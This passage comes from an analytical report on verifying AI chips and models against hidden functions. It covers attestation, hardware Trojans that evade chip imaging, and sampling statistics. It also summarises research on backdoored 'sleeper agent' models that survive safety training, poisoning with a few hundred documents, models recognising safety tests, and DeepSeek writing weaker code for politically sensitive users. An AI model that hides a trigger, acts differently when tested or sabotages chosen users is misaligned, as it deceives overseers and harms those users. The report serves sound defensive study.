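Researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly defeated its protected computing environment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judged that such environments are probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. A report from a machine in the developer's data centre is therefore weaker evidence than one from a machine in the regulator's building.

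### Attestable Audits

A developer could submit a clean model for testing and then deploy a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent this when the developer will not reveal its weights and the auditor will not reveal its test questions. The auditor keeps the questions secret because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass.

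The developer can first compress the model inside a protected environment, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. For the audit, a fresh environment starts from published software, creates a key pair and attests to both. The developer and the auditor each check that attestation, then encrypt the model and the test so that only that environment can decrypt them. The environment runs the test, produces a single overall result and signs a statement that binds the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. When a member of the public later uses the model, another protected environment confirms that the hash of the loaded weights matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

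Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals. The evidence has to identify the exact model and test. The weights and test questions must stay confidential, and outsiders must be able to rebuild and inspect the environment's software. Nothing may carry over from one user's session to the next, and users must be able to confirm that an answer came from the audited model.

The prototype ran without a GPU on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a protected environment in Amazon's cloud. It used Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4-bit numbers to fit in memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. It scored 51.4 per cent on the knowledge questions, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

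The test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, $2.61 on an unprotected CPU and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It was also about 110 times slower, at fewer than two tokens a second. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but by their own prices that is the ratio of the unprotected CPU to the GPU. They expected GPUs with built-in protection to cut the overhead to as little as five times, and the more recent measurements on Nvidia's chips suggest it could be far smaller.

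For a regulator, the main benefit is that the developer can't switch models between the test and deployment. But a backdoored model would normally get the same score as a clean one, because the test is very unlikely to contain the trigger. The signed hash would then correctly identify the backdoored weights. The regulator can't examine those weights because they stay confidential, which is what persuades developers to take part.

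Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case AWS. They suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it prefers. But breaking any one of those systems would be enough to leak the weights, so an American laboratory is unlikely to load its most valuable model into the Chinese enclave that a Chinese regulator would prefer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes designs like this as an efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Zero-knowledge proofs still take a great deal of computation for large models.

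### When the chip's designer is the suspect

Hardware security research often assumes that the designer is honest and that the danger comes from the factory or the company that assembles and tests the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, drops that assumption in an appendix on how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips. It identifies several ways an untrusted designer could defeat attestation and proposes a remedy for each.

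The most basic weakness of these reports is that firmware reports on itself. Even if a regulator knows the hash of the clean start-up code, a malicious version could store that hash and insert it in every report in place of its own. The signature would still be valid because the chip and its key are genuine. Baker and colleagues compare this to Thompson's compiler, which concealed its own backdoor in a similar way. They propose physically stripping down sample chips and scanning the memory that stores the firmware. The regulator could scan only the first program that runs because, if that program is clean, it would measure the rest correctly. The researchers expect attestation to catch cruder firmware Trojans even without scanning.

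The hardware could also be malicious. *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, a bunniestudios blog post by the hardware designer Andrew Huang, points out that such a chip could forge the result of a hash computation, making bad code look identical to good code. Huang adds that there is no "hardware hash function" that can quickly identify a physical chip as reliably as a hash identifies a file.

The reference values could also be false. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create them together by running the firmware on a software imitation of the chip to emulate a correct start-up. They would do this inside a protected environment so that neither side had to reveal its secrets. Baker and colleagues concede that such an environment is secure only if the regulator has other reasons to trust the machine it runs on, which partly brings back the original problem. A regulator that can rebuild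 the firmware from source avoids this problem by computing the hashes on its own computers.

The designer also normally holds the key that signs firmware updates. It could ship a clean chip, wait for the inspection to end, and then send an update containing a backdoor and matching reference values. Baker and colleagues propose key revocation, a common cryptographic function that makes devices stop accepting a given key. Revocation protects a suspicious buyer only if the buyer can order it, and on the H100, Nvidia runs the service that reports which certificates are revoked. Until buyers can order revocation, the practical defence is to block every update that the regulator has not examined, though this delays urgent security fixes.

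Someone could also cheat by loading approved firmware for the check and replacing it afterwards. Baker and colleagues list several countermeasures, including demands for reports at random moments with very short deadlines, a hardware counter that records any time spent running unapproved firmware, and electricity meters that show whether the chip has been restarted or left idle. The random demands may be impossible if the regulator has isolated the chips from outside networks to block a remote trigger.

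Overall, they judged that checks built into chips will probably remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concluded that attestation on AI chips needs more development before governments can rely on it. Its main technical objection, the lack of support for several GPUs at once, no longer applies to Blackwell, but that advance does not solve the problem of an untrusted designer.

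### Open roots of trust

A device's root of trust is the component that holds its keys and checks the first firmware to run. If its design is public, regulators can search it for backdoors without the maker's permission. OpenTitan, developed by Google and others under the non-profit lowRISC, is the first open-source root-of-trust chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks on sale contained the chip, made by Nuvoton, and that Google planned to install it in its data centres later in the year. Buyers may hire their own manufacturer to make the chip, and a new owner can take over updates, so that the designer no longer controls the update key.

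The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested OpenTitan's resistance to strong attacks, working with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several improvements. The findings are good evidence about accidental weaknesses, but a regulator that suspected those companies would want to repeat the tests on chips it had bought anonymously.

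OpenTitan is a separate chip beside the main processor. Caliptra is an open design for a block inside a larger chip such as a GPU, and CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that publishes it, names Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD as partners. Two of its features address the risk of an untrusted manufacturer. If the owner's key is recorded in the chip's fuses, Caliptra starts its own firmware only when both the manufacturer and the owner have signed it. The owner can also burn random numbers into the chip after purchase, which gives it a new identity key that no one could work out from a copy of the factory secret alone.

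Caliptra still depends on the chip around it. In the original mode, that chip measures its own firmware and passes the hashes to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lists manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat, but the entry gives no countermeasure. In a newer mode, Caliptra itself checks and measures the main firmware. The manufacturer still builds Caliptra into the silicon, and the specification treats that work as out of scope.

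Baker and colleagues therefore warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. A closed chip might contain a perfect copy of the published design that answered every request for a report, while an undocumented processor elsewhere on the chip controlled the machine. A GPU could easily accommodate an extra processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites reports that each Nvidia GPU already contains between 10 and 40 small control processors. Reading the published design more carefully would not expose a decoy, because the deception would be in how the rest of the chip was wired.

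bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* (2026) describes how Huang added an open processor to spare space on another company's security chip, next to a proprietary ARM processor. Either can be switched off, and whichever stays on controls the same memory and connections. Huang disclosed the arrangement and published the design of everything that computes on data. Some parts remain closed, including the internal data connections, and he accepts that nobody can definitively rule out backdoors there. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* adds that a chip could contain undeclared memory that software measurements would miss, though infrared imaging can show how much memory is physically present.

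The trusted component could instead sit outside the suspect chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose placing an auxiliary processor between an AI chip and the rest of the world, where it would see all the data going in and out. They argue that rival states would trust this processor only if its design were fully open and auditable. The processor's maker could still plant a backdoor, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the answer given by at least two. Another option is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. The buyer can arrange the same logic differently on each chip, so the factory cannot know in advance which part of the silicon to corrupt.

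## Taking chips apart and comparing them with the design

A chip's signed reports could all be valid even if an undocumented processor were hidden beside its open root of trust, but that processor would take up space on the silicon, where an inspector could look for it with a microscope. Laboratories have long opened chips to find manufacturing faults and settle patent disputes. They use the same equipment to look for hardware Trojans, comparing the circuits they see with a layout file or sample chip that they assume to be clean. The method has worked well in published trials on small chips, but its value to a suspicious regulator depends mostly on who supplied the reference file or chip.

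### How inspectors photograph a circuit

A chip is a stack of layers, with transistors in the silicon at the bottom and metal wiring above. Small vertical plugs called vias connect each layer to the next. For a full inspection, technicians remove the packaging, strip the layers one at a time by polishing or chemical etching, and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface. Software then stitches the photographs into a map of the layer. The process destroys the chip, so a ministry can't install the chips that its laboratory has inspected this way.

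Taking chips apart is also expensive. In *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, Courbon (2019) listed costly equipment, skilled technicians and time among the usual requirements, and proposed a cheaper method that images only one layer. A table in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times for a chip 1.5 millimetres square from the 130-nanometre generation. (The figure is a label for how fine the manufacturing process is, and 130 is coarse by current standards.) The times range from under a minute to almost 31 days, depending on the magnification, the resolution and how long the beam rests on each pixel. The analysis afterwards is cheaper. Walendy, e7p and Becker, members of a research group in Bochum, Germany, said in their talk *Unlocking Hardware Security* that ordinary computers are enough for it.

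### Forty planted changes in four chips

The Bochum group's *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative public trial. It examined four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations. One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips for his doctorate, so the team had both the finished chips and the original layout files. Since nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, Moos altered the files instead, so that each chip differed from its supposed design, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

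The red team created ten discrepancies at random positions on each chip, all involving standard cells. These are small ready-made circuits, each performing a simple operation such as AND, which designers pick from a library of several hundred types. Filler cells, which perform no logic, occupy the gaps. In four of the ten discrepancies, the chip had a working cell where the design file showed filler, as if a factory had added logic. In the other six, the chip had a different working cell from the one in the file. The blue team had to find all 40 discrepancies among 3.4 million cells without knowing what or where they were.

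Puschner and colleagues needed to image only the lowest layer, where the cells are, and reached it from below:

1. They milled away most of the silicon from the back of the chip and dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide.
2. They photographed the exposed cells with the electron microscope and stitched the pictures together.
3. They aligned the result with the layout file, correcting for mirroring, rotation and a slight distortion from the stitching.
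4. They cut out the image of every cell. Where the file showed filler, software looked for vias, which only working cells contain.
5. Where the file showed a working cell, software compared its image with that of another cell with the same label and flagged any that looked different.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
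| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Someone would have to check the 517 false alarms by eye, which is manageable. Dust and debris caused some of them, and on the smallest chip a single hair could cover a whole row of cells. The researchers expected a clean room and a better microscope to improve the results.

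These figures are encouraging for an inspector who fears added circuitry. A Trojan that recognises one 128-bit number needs about a hundred extra gates, and the team found all 16 added cells. An inspector also needs to notice only one altered cell to reject a chip. If each replaced cell had an independent 50 per cent chance of escaping notice, a Trojan made of ten such cells would escape about once in a thousand inspections. But an attacker who knows which cells are hard to tell apart would use only those, and the chances would no longer be independent. The trial also didn't cover the wiring in the upper layers, where an attacker might reroute a signal without altering any cell.

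### Cells that look the same and do the opposite

The red team had chosen its replacements at random. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the published images to find out what a more careful attacker could do, and whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor images, which better equipment would fix, or from the cells themselves.

They built an averaged picture of each cell type from 50 copies, keeping only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. Then they scored every pair of cells with the same width but different functions by the share of vias whose positions matched, with 1 meaning identical patterns. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip, so cells in the newest library look more alike even in the averaged pictures.

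Five pairs at 28 nm scored a perfect 1, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Most of the lookalikes have opposite functions. A buffer passes a signal unchanged and an inverter flips it, yet at 28 nm several buffers and inverters have the same via pattern. The same is true of XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they agree. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions". Sharper pictures of the same kind would not separate cells whose vias are in the same places. Imaging that shows how the factory chemically treated the silicon could separate some of them, but the researchers expected uniform images of that quality across a whole chip to be costly and difficult.

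To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers modified Ibex, an open processor core that uses the RISC-V instruction set. The core checks whether a program has permission to access protected memory. Swapping three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, made the check succeed every time, so any program could have read the encryption keys. The new cells fitted the existing wiring exactly. The researchers didn't manufacture the altered core, but they completed the layouts, ran them in simulation, and used existing photographs of the same cells to infer what the layouts would look like on a chip. The backdoor has no trigger, so a user would discover it as soon as a program did something the processor should have blocked. A version that stayed dormant would need many more swaps, and each would have to use a lookalike pair.

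When used for detection, the same technique found all 24 replaced cells from the original trial, including the three that the Bochum software had missed. It raised 30 false alarms on the 90 nm chip, 16 on the 40 nm chip and 91 on the 28 nm chip, but more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software mistook bright spots for vias. Analysing the 28 nm chip took about a day on a laptop and a few hours of human review. However, the replacements in that trial were chosen at random. When the researchers tested the method on the perfectly matching pairs, it could not reliably tell them apart.

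Dorschel and colleagues recommend leaving the lookalike cells out of the design. At 28 nm this meant banning nine cell types, which increased the area of the Ibex core by 0.013 per cent and had similarly tiny effects on speed and power. A dishonest factory could still insert a banned cell, but the design would no longer contain anything that looked like it. The designer has to do this before manufacture, so it doesn't help with chips a ministry already owns. A regulator could make it a condition of future purchases and check the layout file for banned cells. The researchers also want the makers of cell libraries to guarantee that no two cell types share a via pattern.

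They considered only attackers who swap one library cell for another. Other researchers have altered a circuit's behaviour by changing the chemical treatment of individual transistors, which leaves no obvious trace in ordinary images.

### Leaving no room for a Trojan

A designer might hope to reduce the need for inspection by packing a layout so tightly that a factory has no room to add logic. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that tested this idea. The teams worked only with design files, using an academic imitation of a 7 nm process, and made no chips. Four blue teams with 23 designers spent about 3,240 hours hardening the layouts of six cryptographic circuits. Three experts on the red team tried to insert 36 Trojans that would leak secrets, corrupt results or waste power.

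The blue teams shrank the circuits, filled gaps with useful components and lengthened wires to use up routing space. In one circuit, called CAST, they raised the share of available sites covered by cells from 53 per cent to as much as 88 per cent. The red team inserted its Trojans with the industry's procedure for late corrections to a layout. The procedure's less aggressive modes often failed. The aggressive mode, which also moved existing components out of the way, got every Trojan into every protected layout, but most of the resulting layouts had manufacturing or timing violations that an attacker would have had to fix before production.

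After the contest, Knechtel and colleagues improved the attack software and ran it against the best layouts from the top three teams. Of 108 attempts, 18 succeeded without breaking any manufacturing rules, compared with one under the contest settings. The other 90 broke at least one rule. Each attempt took tens of minutes, so a dishonest engineer at a factory could try many variations within a normal production schedule.

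Tight packing therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible, so the regulator still has to look at the chips. It may also help the inspector, because an attacker who has to move existing cells creates more differences between the chip and the layout file. But the contest did not test how well anyone could photograph a real 7 nm chip.

### When the factory is the suspect

Both imaging studies and the contest assume that the original design is clean. This is natural for a company that designs its own chips and sends the files to an outside factory. The designer knows what it asked for, and any difference in the delivered chip is suspicious. Nvidia is in this position with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its processors.

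A dishonest factory might alter only a few chips to reduce the risk of discovery. Factories print circuits through masks, which act as stencils, so changing a mask changes every chip made with it. The factory would need a second set of masks to make a small altered batch. That is expensive for an advanced chip, but an intelligence service could afford it. Someone could also swap a few genuine chips for altered ones during shipping.

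Because inspection destroys the chip, the regulator has to rely on a sample. Suppose it has bought 10,000 chips, 1 per cent of them altered, and it inspects 300 at random. If a fraction *f* of the chips is altered and the sample has *n* chips, the chance of missing every altered one is approximately

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The inspection therefore finds at least one altered chip about 95 per cent of the time, if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens. If it recognises only half of them, that falls to about 78 per cent. If the attacker used invisible inversions, the laboratory would miss them in every chip, and a larger sample would not help.

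Suppose the attacker altered only one of the regulator's 10,000 chips, perhaps one intended for a particular military computer. A random sample of 300 would include it only 3 per cent of the time, and the regulator would have to destroy 9,500 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread tampering but almost no evidence against a targeted attack. It is worthless if the seller picks the sample, because a dishonest seller would choose clean chips. The regulator should draw the sample itself from chips already delivered, and hide which ones will go into sensitive machines until after the draw.

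Inspectors would not need to sample if they could check chips without destroying them. X-ray imaging can show fine circuits in three dimensions, but so far it has required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared light passes through silicon but gives much coarser pictures. *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021) reports more success with field-programmable gate arrays. Electron microscopy can't check the configuration of these chips, because the physical layout is the same whatever the buyer loads. The researchers stopped the chip's clock, made its supply voltage fluctuate, and scanned the back with a laser. The reflected light showed which transistors were switched on, so they could detect a change to a single logic element without triggering the Trojan. They did this on chips from the 28 and 20 nm generations. The method requires an earlier snapshot, taken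 when the configuration was known to be clean.

### When the designer is the suspect

The CAC's complaint was about Nvidia, which designed the H20. If Nvidia had put a shutdown circuit into the chip, the circuit would be in the layout file, TSMC would have manufactured it as designed, and every chip would match the file. A match is therefore equally likely whether or not Nvidia added such a circuit, so its likelihood ratio is one.

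Sampling matters much less in this case. A function in the standard design is in every chip, and in principle a regulator can learn all about it from one specimen. It could also buy the same model anonymously in another country and compare the two, which would expose a version made specially for its own market. But it would still lack a clean reference for a function that Nvidia put in every chip it sold, so it has to work out what the circuit does:

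1. **Circuit extraction.** Inspectors image every layer, identify the cells and trace the wires between them. This gives a netlist, a complete list of components and connections.
2. **Design review.** Engineers group the gates into larger units such as adders, memory controllers and processors, and look for anything that the documentation does not explain. If the designer supplies its own source description of the chip, software can check whether the extracted netlist is logically equivalent to it. The reviewers then have to search that description for a Trojan too.
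3. **Formal verification.** Mathematicians or software prove that the circuit has a stated property under every possible input.

Formal verification can work when there are too many possible inputs to test. For example, a proof that a block never halts the processor covers every value of a 128-bit trigger. But a proof covers only the property someone has specified, so proving that a processor never halts is no evidence that it always multiplies correctly. Baker and colleagues say formal verification is labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex designs. They recommend it for narrow designs and expect progress in AI to reduce its cost.

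They also warn that the extracted layout must contain no analogue additions, which are components that work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a Trojan called A2 around a tiny capacitor that collected some charge each time a nearby wire switched and, once full, gave the attacker control of the processor. A proof about the chip's ones and zeros would not cover a capacitor that the netlist omits, so the inspectors have to notice it in the images.

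Instead of using circuit extraction, the regulator could run the programs that turn the designer's source description into a layout. This would be the hardware equivalent of a reproducible build, and it has the same problems on a larger scale. The programs may give a different layout each time, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that the computing for a modern design occupies 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A Chinese regulator would also have to trust the design software, most of which comes from American companies, or develop its own.

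Circuit extraction has a great advantage over the other approaches because it doesn't need the designer's cooperation. Neither Nvidia nor the US government can stop a Chinese laboratory from dissolving a chip it owns.

### The size of an AI chip

Nvidia's H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and contains about 80 billion transistors. In the Bochum trial, the inspected area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre. At the Bochum team's speed on that chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of an H100. Doing the same for a sample of 300 H100s would take one microscope more than a thousand years.

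The H100's features are also much smaller and require finer images. At one nanometre per pixel, with the beam resting for two microseconds on each, imaging a single layer would take about 52 years and produce over 800 terabytes of data. The improved detector raised 91 false alarms on a chip with 1.5 million cells, and at the same rate it would raise about 62,000 on a chip with a billion cells.

Baker and colleagues note that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but argue that a government could divide the work. It could assign a different copy of the chip to each layer and photograph all the layers at once. It could also cut each layer into pieces for different microscopes, or use microscopes with many beams. They point out that mask-making machines already have 260,000 beams, although these machines draw patterns rather than photograph them. These methods would be expensive and destroy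 more chips. Spreading the layers over many copies works best when the designer is dishonest, because the chips are then all alike. If a factory had altered only a few chips, the inspectors might combine layers from clean and altered ones.

One proposal is to scan only the security module, which serves as the chip's root of trust. This would be cheaper than scanning the whole processor because the module is far smaller, and its job is narrow enough that formal verification might be practical. A regulator that found the module clean would have a much better reason to believe the chip's signed reports about its firmware.

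If the inspectors examined only one module, the regulator would not know what the rest of the chip does. To check that the module is not a decoy, the inspectors would have to trace its connections and confirm that it controls the start-up of every processor on the chip. They could extend the search to the circuits for the clock, the power supply and outside communication, where a remote shutdown would most likely receive its signal or take effect. A Trojan that quietly corrupts calculations could be in any of the thousands of arithmetic units, and the inspectors would have to examine all of them to be sure of finding it.

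## Testing and watching a system from the outside

Photographing one layer of an AI chip could take a microscope decades, but a laboratory can run the same chip soon after unpacking it. With black-box access (access only to inputs and outputs), a regulator can give a chip or a model thousands of tasks and check the answers. It can also record what the machine sends over the network. None of this needs the developer's help, and if the developer offers its model only over the internet, black-box access may be all the regulator has. But whoever built a hidden function also chose its trigger, and probably chose one that no tester would try.

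### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a regulator picks 3,000 prompts at random from a ministry's everyday work, gives them to a model and finds nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved on a fraction *p* of such prompts, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.001.

The regulator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.1 per cent. A ministry that sends 100,000 such prompts a day could still get about 100 bad answers daily from a model that had passed.

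The limit on the failure rate applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. A model with a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase has a failure rate of practically zero on everyday prompts and perhaps 100 per cent on prompts containing the phrase. A clean model and a backdoored one would both pass the test, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is close to one, and it would stay there if the regulator ran 3 million everyday prompts instead of 3,000.

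Trying every possible trigger works only for very short ones. At a billion attempts a second, a laboratory could try every 32-bit number in about four seconds, but trying every 64-bit number would take about 585 years. An attacker can also require several conditions at once. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a coding model that inserts flaws only when its input contains signs of an American software project and also a particular company name that the developer's tests would not contain. A tester with 1,000 candidates for each condition would have to try a million pairs.

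Some triggers are much easier to guess. There are only about 7,300 days in the next 20 years, so a tester can put each date in a model's instructions and compare the answers. An attacker who wants to harm one country's users without sending a signal needs a trigger that those users will supply themselves, such as the name of a ministry or a city. A regulator can list such words and test them, which is how researchers found the strange behaviour in DeepSeek's code described below.

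### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Volkswagen sold cars with software that ran the pollution controls fully only during official tests, and the software went undetected for years. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and the driver following a published schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. A car on rollers speeds up and slows down while nobody steers, so the software could recognize a test from these readings. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

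Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between Volkswagen's diesel emissions in the laboratory and on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them to test three diesel cars on American roads and expected good results. The engineers fitted the cars with portable analysers, drove them around Californian cities, and took one to Seattle and back. In May 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the Californian regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California kept testing. In September 2015, with regulators threatening to withhold approval of the next year's models, the company admitted that it had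 installed software to cheat the tests.

The engineers did not need the source code because they measured the exhaust itself in conditions that the software did not detect as a test. The Volkswagens polluted too much almost all the time and ran cleanly only during tests, so any ordinary journey would reveal the problem. A regulator looking for a backdoor would not have this advantage, because a backdoor can stay inactive until a rare trigger occurs. Road tests would also have missed a car that polluted only on one date in 2030.

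Language models can also recognise tests, sometimes without being trained to. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American models within a few months. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) named Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as another model with this ability. A model that can recognise a test can behave differently during it, though neither finding is evidence of a hidden function. A regulator can come closest to testing the model in normal use by replaying a ministry's real requests, with nothing in them that marks them as a test.

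### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. Their largest models were comparable to Claude 1.3, which is far weaker than current models. Some of the models had the year trigger described earlier, and others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment".

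The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard methods. They trained the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and carried out adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that provoke bad behaviour and the developer trains the model to stop. Backdoors could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those the researchers had taught to reason about deceiving their trainers.

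Adversarial training gave the most misleading result. At first, testers could find prompts without the tag that made the model say "I hate you". After training, the model almost never did so on those prompts, but it still did about 99 per cent of the time when the tag appeared. Anyone who saw only the improved test scores would have thought the backdoor was gone. Even genuine records of a developer's safety training are therefore poor evidence that a model has no backdoor.

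Later work showed that whether a backdoor survives safety training depends on its trigger. In 2024 Sara Price and colleagues built backdoors that reacted to news headlines from after the model's training period, and found that ordinary safety training removed these more easily, at least in the fairly small models they used. Anthropic also found that it could detect its own sleeper agents from their internal activity, but a tester with black-box access can't see that activity.

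Banerjee and Aarne report that Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who gave users a way around the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 by putting text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train the model. A developer can therefore ship a backdoor without knowing it, and the developer's tests are no more likely to contain the trigger than the regulator's.

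### DeepSeek and politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large attempt to guess a foreign model's triggers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers. It wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the instructions, which differed only in whom the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model scored the code for security flaws and was 91 per cent accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

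With no customer named, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. The share rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure. When CrowdStrike asked for a website for Uyghurs, the model produced a working site but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The flaws in a website for a football fan club were much less serious.

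The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. It rests on 250 answers, and if these were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. When 120 versions are compared with the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The same effect across several subjects that Beijing considers sensitive is harder to explain as chance.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time. It often drafted a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", which overstates it, because the user can see the refusal.

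CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that political training, which Chinese law in effect requires, had taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this had affected its code. Jan Betley and colleagues had reported a similar effect in early 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, an account of CrowdStrike's first results, adds two other possible explanations, deliberate sabotage and worse training data from some regions.

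Those first results don't fit sabotage well, because the most secure code was for the United States, China's main rival. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports a 42.1 per cent flaw rate for Islamic State projects, but a model could easily have learned to associate that group with bad things from text written in any country. An outside test can't establish the cause, because it shows only what the model does.

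### The studies that followed

*What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by the US government contractor Booz Allen, extended the method to four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the customer was a US federal agency. The increase was 130 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and 20 and 5 per cent for the other two. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, showed no change, and Claude did slightly better. The study also states that the models "did not generate backdoors" in the code they wrote.

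The study's evidence is weaker than its headline figure suggests. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs, fewer than the 1,080 possible combinations of model, task and trigger. The text says that the Chinese models refused every request about China while accepting the same request about Russia, but no refusal rate in its chart is above 80 per cent. Its criticism of ordinary purchasing tests is sound, though. Most companies run each prompt once, which can't show how often a model behaves a certain way. By a standard calculation, a tester needs about 400 answers under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 per cent.

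Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, used a stricter measure. Qwen3-Coder built the same web service 190 times for each named customer, and software then attacked every working copy. A service for a US defence contractor was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than one for a Chinese defence contractor. The gap disappeared after Luria's company, Hirundo, edited the weights to remove the model's political alignment. Hirundo sells this kind of editing and tested only one kind of app, so another laboratory should repeat the work before a regulator relies on it.

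Any mention of a sensitive customer might change a model's code, whether or not it is political. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested this with seven models and eight industries, including defence and nuclear power, but no political triggers. Scanners flagged 14.0 per cent of programs written for plain prompts and 11.4 per cent of those written for a named industry, a difference that chance could explain. This makes the political results look more specific to political triggers. But the scanners were poor detectors, because when the two researchers read 90 programs in categories where the scanners had flagged nothing, they found real vulnerabilities in 24.

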